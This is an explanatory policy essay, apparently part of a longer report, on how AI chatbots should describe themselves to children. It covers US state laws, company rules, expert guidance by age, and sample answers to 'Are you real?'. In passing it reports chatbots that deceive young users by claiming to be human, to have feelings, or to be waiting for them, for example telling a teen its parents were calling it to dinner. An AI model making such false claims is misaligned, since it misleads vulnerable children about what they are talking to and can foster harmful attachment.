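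Anthropic requires users of its own Claude apps to be at least 18. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 says the model should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. A user can still set up a game in which Claude plays a human. Unlike New York's rule, which depends on what the chatbot says, this one depends on what the person asking wants. When Google opened its Gemini chatbot to some children under 13 in 2025, through accounts that parents manage, it advised the parents to explain that Gemini isn't human.

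Character.AI went further than other developers. In November 2025, it ended open-ended chat for users under 18, after first limiting them to two hours a day. This removed the private conversations in which characters had claimed to be real, though minors could still use the characters to make stories and videos.

A company can change its own rules at any time, and outsiders may have no way to enforce them. OpenAI supported binding rules in early 2026, when it and Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots. They withdrew the measure after other child safety groups criticised it. SB 1119 builds on that proposal, according to the Assembly committee.

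### Objections to New York's law

Most published criticism of New York's law concerns its breadth. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, said that several categories were broadly worded or undefined. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), she asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York business association, gave the example of an AI tutor that tells a pupil, "I think you did a great job on that answer." The memo concerned an earlier version, but the final law still bans personal opinions, and a strict reader might also call the remark flattery.

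Not all of the memo's examples are convincing. According to the memo, the ban on unprompted questions about emotions would cover "How can I help you today?", which isn't about emotions. The final law also met some of the memo's objections by dropping the pronoun ban and the provision allowing users to sue.

The Business Council also objected that an operator could be liable even if its chatbot said "I am an AI" in every interaction, and it wanted disclosure to count as a defence. That objection still applies, because the final law provides no such defence. The defence would make sense in the dragon's case, but as a general rule it would be too generous, since a character can admit to being software and still beg a lonely boy not to leave.

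The law may also deprive children of some harmless fiction. Read literally, it covers an AI Cleopatra that a history class might interview, because Cleopatra was a real, human individual. The exemption for research tools doesn't apply if the chatbot can talk about anything else. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues more generally that restrictions on content can cut children off from useful technology. Ambrose, who works for a technology policy institute, prefers parental controls and safeguards against specific harms.

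The law's supporters reply that the features are dangerous in any kind of product. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) says that children who start by asking a general chatbot about homework may move on to personal matters, and then take its answers as advice from a trusted friend. In the Assembly debate, the sponsor Alex Bores said that companies that can't make chatbots safe for children should not offer them to children, according to Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors* (2026), a machine-written summary. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously.

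These replies explain why the law covers general chatbots, but they don't address the dragon. At the signing, Hochul read from a letter by a mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot. She also said that minors would no longer have access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends" (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Other clauses already cover encouraging suicide and claiming a relationship, so neither concern requires a ban on openly fictional creatures.

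The better argument for a broad ban is that it is easier to enforce. An investigator can read a transcript and see that a character said it was alive, but often can't tell whether the child believed it. An exception for fiction would also tempt companies to label AI girlfriends as fiction.

### Checking the ages of adults and children

Under New York's law, adults must go through an age check before using the listed features, because an operator may offer those features only to users it has checked and found not to be minors. The Business Council said that this contradicts the law's definition of a covered minor, which requires the operator to know that the user is under 18. But the two provisions can work together, because an operator that doesn't know a user's age has met one condition for offering the features and must still check the user's age.

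Until New York issues detailed rules, an operator may take a user's word that she is a minor but not that she is an adult, so typing in a birth date won't be enough. The operator must offer more than one way to check age, including one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must then delete the information unless another law requires keeping it. These limits reduce the risk to privacy, but adults still have to hand over some information to use features that are legal for them.

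California lets chatbot operators either determine each user's age or protect everyone as if they were children. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that phones and computers will ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account and pass an age bracket to each app. This method is less reliable for chatbots opened in a web browser. The state's proposed rules would let operators of those chatbots use methods such as estimating age from a face or checking an identity document.

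Ambrose opposes checking every user's age and suggests letting parents mark a device as belonging to a child. Apps with age-restricted content would then have to look for the mark. Most adults would avoid age checks, but the mark would protect only children whose parents had set it.

### One rule for everyone under 18

New York, California and Washington all define a minor or child as anyone under 18, so each state sets the same limits on what a character may say to a 4-year-old as to a 17-year-old. California's rules change slightly at 16, but only on memory and parents' power to block access. California also requires notices to suit a child, which lets operators word them differently for different ages.

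A lack of age information need not prevent California from setting different rules for younger and older minors. The signals that apps receive will show whether a user is under 13, 13 to 15, or 16 to 17. The June version of SB 1119 would have required operators to assess how risks differ "across age groups and developmental stages", but the final law omits this requirement.

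## Rules for self-description at different ages

A law that treats a 5-year-old and a 17-year-old alike may be sensible, because one rule is easier to write and enforce than several. But a developer who follows such a law must still decide what a character says when a child asks what it is, and the same words may not suit both ages. The developer can choose mainly between four rules.

### Four candidate rules

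The strictest rule would ban human-like characters for everyone under 18. A ban would protect children who never think to ask what they are talking to, and no one would have to judge whether a question was sincere. Children would lose some stories but could find others elsewhere. In *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, a May 2026 opinion article, Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker stop short of a ban, but they want designers to limit human-like behaviour in products for minors and to allow rapport only where it serves a purpose such as tutoring.

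A ban on "human-like" characters would be hard to define because the term could refer to how a character looks or how it talks. Jayathilake and Ma warn that a robot face or a plain interface may protect children less than designers assume, because conversation itself can lead them to see a person. A ban on only characters that look human would still allow a talking tree that children treat as a friend, while a ban on everything that talks like a person would remove most chatbots.

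A more permissive rule allows suitable fiction as long as the AI always answers sincere questions truthfully. Gausen and colleagues proposed this for users of every age. Children can enjoy the pretense and still get the truth when they want it. The AI also doesn't need to know a user's age to follow the rule. But the rule doesn't help a child who already believes the character, because she has no reason to ask.

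Regular reminders would reach that child. The American Psychological Association (APA) recommended them for adolescents in a 2025 health advisory, summarised in The Learning Scientists' *AI and Adolescent Well-Being*. Mitchell Prinstein, the APA's chief of psychology, told a US Senate subcommittee that most AI platforms lack frequent reminders. Prinstein (2025) says in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* that a chatbot may even tell a teenager to come back in half an hour because its parents are calling it to dinner. A reminder an hour later might correct that impression, but a rule against such lies would prevent it.

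Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?* suggests reminding teenagers that chatbots may give wrong information and should not replace human professionals. Teenagers who already know they are talking to software could still learn from these reminders, which need not repeat that the chatbot isn't human.

The last option is to vary the rules by age. A preschooler might hear a spoken explanation before and after every game, while a 16-year-old might see one line at the start and get a true answer whenever she asks. A teenager who keeps hearing "I'm a computer that talks" will probably stop listening. Developers could combine this with the other rules, for example by requiring true answers at every age and reminders only for younger children.

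### What professionals advise at each age

Several organisations already give advice by age. The most detailed medical source is *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Robert Grundmeier and colleagues published in *Pediatrics* in March 2026. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where they work, summarises the review's advice for three age groups. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots and Your Child* (2026) also uses three groups, but with different age boundaries.

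| Stage | Children's Hospital of Philadelphia | Common Sense Media |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest | Age 0–5: put human interaction first, and view AI content together | Age 5 and under: no chatbots |
| Middle | Age 6–11: encourage a questioning attitude | Age 6–12: limited use, alongside an adult |
| Oldest | Age 12 and over: set boundaries, and don't let AI replace social life | Age 13 and over: supervised use for homework and creativity |

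Common Sense Media adds that nobody under 18 should use AI for "friendship" or emotional support. The hospital's review is less strict about teenagers. It notes that some literature suggests AI companionship might ease loneliness, but warns that depending on it can reduce time with other people.

The review's evidence is thinner than its place in a medical journal might suggest. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the researchers drew on 55 published works. Nearly three dozen were peer-reviewed studies, and the rest included news articles, blog posts and pending legislation. Grundmeier says children in early and middle childhood may be unable to tell AI from human interaction. This worry is reasonable, but it covers ages 0 to 11, and most 4-year-olds shown pictures of robots already treated them as machines.

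Most of this advice tells parents when to allow a chatbot and what to say about it, not developers what the chatbot should say about itself. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry (AACAP) asks parents to explain that AI companions are tools and "not real friends, therapists, or partners", but doesn't suggest different wording for different ages. UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, which now also covers AI companions, sets out ten requirements for governments and companies. One is to provide transparency and explainability for children, but none of the ten headings mentions an age. UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* (2026) compares regulation in six jurisdictions and calls for preventing harm before it happens.

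The most specific professional guidance on self-description concerns teenagers. In *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) reports on consultations with child development experts and a two-day workshop that also included AI companies and child-safety organisations. Participants agreed that a chatbot should never leave users under 18 unsure whether it is human, and should not imply that it is sentient. They also ruled out romantic role-play and phrases such as "only I understand you". They did not settle whether a fictional character may claim physical sensations, or how to adjust protections to a user's stage of development. Neugnot-Cerioli notes that these expert judgments don't prove long-term effects.

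### Does the case for staged rules hold up?

Rules that change with age make sense only if children's understanding also changes with age, if developers can find words to match it, and if they know roughly how old a user is.

Research on pretend play, testimony and robots provides good evidence that preschoolers differ from older children, but much weaker evidence that, say, 12-year-olds differ from 15-year-olds. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that a child's stage of development shapes the form anthropomorphism takes, and that using one design for all ages is risky for younger children. But many of the studies they reviewed did not report ages precisely. Their finding that romantic attachment appears only in adolescence comes from a single study, so it can't show that younger children never form one. Age 12 was studied most, and few studies included 17-year-olds or children under 6.

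Children of the same age also differ a great deal. Radesky and colleagues cite a study of children aged 6 to 10 in which 46 percent believed that an AI assistant could think, 65 percent that it could be a friend, and 41 percent that they could trust it with a secret. A child's age is therefore a poor guide to which of these she believes. Children's circumstances matter too. In a British survey that Neugnot-Cerioli cites, 35 percent of 9- to 17-year-olds said that chatting with an AI felt like talking to a friend, compared with 50 percent of those with special educational needs or a health condition that required professional help.

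The usual age limits also have practical origins. Neugnot-Cerioli starts adolescence at 13 because most platforms allow independent use from that age, while Prinstein uses "adolescence" for roughly ages 10 to 25. No experiment has found that children's understanding of chatbots changes at 13.

Developers can fail to match the wording to a child's age. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study in which researchers filmed 14 young children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy that runs on generative AI. When a 5-year-old declared love for it, the toy answered with a "friendly reminder" to keep to the guidelines. When a 3-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said that it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. The first reply contains nothing false, but it would mean little to a 5-year-old and might hurt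 the child. The second was literally true but useless in a game of pretend.

Older children also notice mismatched language. In *Lilo* (2026), children talked with two AI characters, Sagi and Reut, who played children. One participant used the word "empathetic" and noticed that the characters didn't comment on it, whereas children her age would have told her it sounded grown-up. Another said you could tell it was AI from the way they talked. But one child said the characters strongly reminded him of real children, so developers can't rely on clumsy speech to reveal that a character is AI.

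Workshop participants in Neugnot-Cerioli's project wrote two replies to a teenager whose best friend was jealous. Both recommended a calm talk and a clear boundary, but one also said, "I went through jealousy in friendships at your age", and asked the teenager to report back so that they could plan the next message together. Participants consistently judged this kind of reply riskier, although the advice was equally sound. The exercise did not test how teenagers of different ages understood the two replies.

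Researchers could test whether wording should change with age by giving 5-year-olds and 9-year-olds the explanations written for both ages. If both groups understood both versions equally well, developers could use one wording for everyone. Until someone runs this experiment, the case for age-specific wording rests on common sense about vocabulary and on what children of each age tend to misunderstand.

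The hardest condition to meet is knowing a user's age. Radesky and colleagues report that children can reach these products through browsers, app stores and school devices "with minimal to no age gating". Better checks won't fully solve the problem, because the age signals that California will require put everyone under 13 in one bracket. A model could use them to distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, where there is hardly any evidence for different wording, but not a 4-year-old from a 12-year-old, where the evidence is best.

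A developer who sells a talking toy for 3-year-olds has a fair idea of how old its users will be. But when siblings share a general chatbot on a family tablet, even a correct age in the account settings doesn't show which of them is using it.

These problems matter less for the core of an answer, because "No, I'm a computer program" is true whoever asks. Age affects how much a model should add, which words it should use and how clearly it should mark a story as fiction. A wrong guess about those is easier to correct than a false answer.

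### Not claiming feelings and denying them

A character can avoid saying "I'm lonely", or it can go further and say "I can't feel lonely". Parga-Belinkie's *How AI Chatbots Affect Kids*, written for the American Academy of Pediatrics, takes the second approach and tells parents that "chatbots can't think or feel". This statement is short, a young child can follow it, and it may relieve a child who feels guilty about switching the character off. Statements of this kind also changed children's beliefs about the robot Nao.

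Philosophers disagree about whether a model could feel anything, so a character that flatly denies having feelings overstates what is known. The model's own statements aren't evidence either way, because a company can train it to say it has feelings or to deny them. A child who hears a flat denial and later learns that experts disagree may wonder what else the chatbot overstated.

Developers can avoid most of this dispute by sticking to facts about the software. A chatbot has no stomach, so it isn't hungry. An ordinary chatbot produces text when a user writes to it and doesn't think about her between messages, so it wasn't waiting for her after school. Some newer assistants work in the background and would need a different explanation. Facts like these are enough to correct "I missed you all weekend" without settling what consciousness is.

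If a 9-year-old asks, "Do you have feelings?", a model could say, "I'm a computer program, and I don't have feelings like yours." Even someone who thinks a model might feel something could accept this answer, because the model has no body and no childhood. But the phrase "like yours" could make a curious child think the program has feelings of another kind.

A 16-year-old can cope with a fuller answer, such as that people disagree about whether an AI could feel anything and that the model's own claims wouldn't settle the question. But this uncertainty can also give a teenager a reason to keep talking. If Hannah, the 15-year-old whose AI boyfriend kept her up before an exam, hears that nobody knows whether he suffers, she may stay up even later. The model should therefore discuss the subject only if she asks, and then add that it isn't waiting for her when the app is closed.

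Even a careful statement of uncertainty might conflict with other rules. It could look like the implied sentience that Neugnot-Cerioli's experts want to exclude, and New York's law assumes that chatbots are not sentient. A cautious operator might have the model say only that it is a program, that its words aren't evidence of feelings, and that the question is a good one to discuss with a teacher.

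### A table of rules by age and claim

The table combines the four age bands with the main kinds of reality claim. In the last column, "direct" means researchers tested something similar with children of about that age, using a machine or a description of one. "Inference" means the rule follows from research on pretend play, memory or trust in speakers. "Caution" means the main reason for the rule is the harm a mistake could do. "Open" means there is too little evidence to recommend anything.

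| Age | Claim about | Don't say outside a story | If she sincerely asks | Start and end of a story | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | Being human | "I'm a girl like you" | "No, I'm a computer that talks" | Say aloud "Let's pretend" and "The game is over" | Inference |
| 3–5 | Being alive or somewhere | "I'm in your garden" | "I'm not alive, and I can't come to your house" | Add "in the story" when naming a place | Inference |
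| 3–5 | Feelings | "I'm sad when you go" | Open | Give the feeling to the character: "The dragon is sad" | Caution |
| 3–5 | Relationship | "I'm your best friend" | Open | Stop without asking her to stay | Caution |
| 6–10 | Being human | "I'm a real person" | "No, I'm a computer program, and nobody is typing" | Say that the story is pretend, and say when it stops | Direct for the answer, inference for the story |
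| 6–10 | Being alive or somewhere | "I was at the beach with you" | "I have no body, so I can't go anywhere" | Afterwards, say which events were made up | Direct for being alive, inference for the rest |
| 6–10 | Feelings | "I missed you" | "I wasn't waiting, and I don't have feelings like yours" | Give the feeling to the character | Direct, but for a flat denial |
| 6–10 | Relationship | "You're my best friend" | "We can play, but I can't be a friend the way a person can" | Stop without asking her to stay | Caution, since experiments conflict |
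| 11–14 | Being human | "I'm a trained therapist" | "No, I'm an AI, and no person is writing this" | Name the role at the start, and drop it when she asks | Inference |
| 11–14 | Being alive or somewhere | "My parents are calling me to dinner" | "I have no body, home or family" | Keep the character's past out of real advice | Caution |
| 11–14 | Feelings | "My weekend was worse without you" | "I wasn't waiting for you, and that line was only part of the story" | Open | Direct, but only for first impressions |
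| 11–14 | Relationship | "We're soulmates" | "No, I'm software, and I won't play your girlfriend" | No romantic stories | Caution |
| 15–17 | Being human | "I'm 17 too" | "No, I'm an AI, and no person is writing this" | One line at the start, and drop the role when she asks | Inference |
| 15–17 | Being alive or somewhere | "I live near you" | "I have no body or home" | Open | Caution |
| 15–17 | Feelings | "It hurts when you leave" | "People disagree about whether an AI could feel anything, and my word wouldn't settle it" | Open | Caution |
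| 15–17 | Relationship | "I need you" | "No, I'm software, and closing the app doesn't leave me waiting" | No romantic stories | Caution |

Answers about whether the AI is human hardly change with the child's age, because the truth is simple and no child needs a different version of it. Answers about feelings and relationships change more. The evidence is weakest for relationships, where every rule rests mainly on caution. UNICEF's research office (UNICEF Innocenti, 2026) describes the evidence across the whole field as sparse and says that AI has spread far faster than the evidence has grown.

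I left two answers open for the youngest children because the obvious candidates have opposite faults.

"Computers don't get sad" is easy to follow but may claim too much, while "not like yours" requires a 4-year-old to notice a small qualification. "I'm not your friend" could hurt a child who has just hugged the toy, as some children did in the University of Cambridge study. Its researchers recommend limiting how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them, but a child may still offer friendship without encouragement.

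The advice on marking stories also needs testing. Nobody seems to have checked whether a toy saying "Let's pretend" signals pretence to a child as well as a mother's smile and tone of voice do.

"No romantic stories" means the character never plays the user's partner. A 17-year-old could still get help with a love story about two invented people. Gausen and colleagues would let a model play a girlfriend, but the workshop experts and several state laws rule out that role for minors.

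### A dragon answers "Are you real?"

Suppose a child is playing a game with an AI character, a dragon guarding a cave. The dragon has said that it was lonely before she came. In the middle of the story she asks, "Are you real?", and nothing shows whether she is still playing. As with the girl's question to the ghost, the safer course is to answer sincerely. The answers below are suggestions that nobody has tested on children.

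The dragon could say aloud to a 5-year-old, "No, I'm a pretend dragon. A computer is making my voice. Do you want to play some more, or stop?"

She probably uses the word "pretend" already. Because young children often take "real" to mean "genuine", a bare "no" might lead her to conclude that the real dragon is somewhere else. The sentence about the computer explains where the voice comes from without the term "AI", which she may not know. The answer doesn't mention feelings, since she didn't ask about them. Unlike Gabbo's reply about the imaginary present, the final question lets her return to the cave, and it makes stopping just as easy.

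The AI could tell a 9-year-old a little more: "No, the dragon is made up. I'm a computer program, so nobody is typing this, and there's no dragon waiting in a cave when you go. Shall we carry on with the story?"

This answer separates the dragon from the program that plays it. "Nobody is typing" addresses a mistake that children of this age might well make, since those asked to guess whether SmartBot or a teacher had made something leaned towards the teacher. The empty cave corrects the idea that the dragon is lonely without her. The answer also gives reasons, because 9-year-olds tended to doubt speakers who said only that something was real. That experiment tested claims that something exists, so its result may not apply to claims that something doesn't.

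For a 13-year-old, the model could stop speaking as the dragon and answer, "No, I'm an AI playing a dragon, and no person is writing this. Being lonely was just part of the story. We can keep going if you like."

She knows that dragons don't exist, so if she is sincere, she probably wants to know who is writing or whether the character meant what it said. The answer covers both. It includes no question about whether she is all right and no praise for asking, because she may have been joking and could find either embarrassing. It also includes no appeal for sympathy, such as "I'm only an AI, and I wish I could be more."

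For a 16-year-old, the model could state the facts and let her decide whether to continue: "You're talking to an AI playing a part, not a real dragon or a person. When the dragon says it's lonely, that's a line in the story."

This answer covers several meanings of "real", so it works whichever one she meant. If she then asks whether an AI could be lonely, the model can reply that people disagree and that its own word wouldn't settle the matter. Including this in the first answer would raise a question she may not have been asking.

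A child of any age might reply, "I know, but pretend you are." The model can then go back to playing the dragon and say that it is as real as the mountain, because she has made clear that this is part of the game. If she asks again in a different tone, or asks whether a person is there, the model should step out of character again and repeat the same facts. Changing them to suit the story would make the earlier answer look like part of the game too.

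### When the user's age is unknown

Most general chatbots have to answer without knowing how old a user is. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reports that 42 percent of 13- and 14-year-olds use AI, and some younger children do too. A developer therefore can't assume that everyone who enters a suitable birth date is a teenager. The experts in Neugnot-Cerioli's project recommend that a model behave conservatively whenever it has little context, as in many private chats with teenagers.

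The answer for 9-year-olds is a reasonable default for text. A younger child who can read will understand most of it, and an adult will find it a little plain but clear. A device that speaks should start with the answer for 5-year-olds, because a child who can't read may be listening.

A model can use clues in the conversation to estimate a user's age, but it should give some clues more weight than others. If a user mentions her third-grade teacher, the model can use simpler words and make it clearer that the story is made up. If she says she is 18, that alone shouldn't give her access to an AI boyfriend, because a 13-year-old has an obvious reason to say the same thing. Adults would therefore have to prove their age before some kinds of role-play, and they might resent it.

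A model also shouldn't make a child give her age before it tells her whether it is real. She may not want to share her age, and she might think the delay means the answer depends on who she is. The model can tell her straight away that it is a computer program, then judge from her next question how much more she wants to know.
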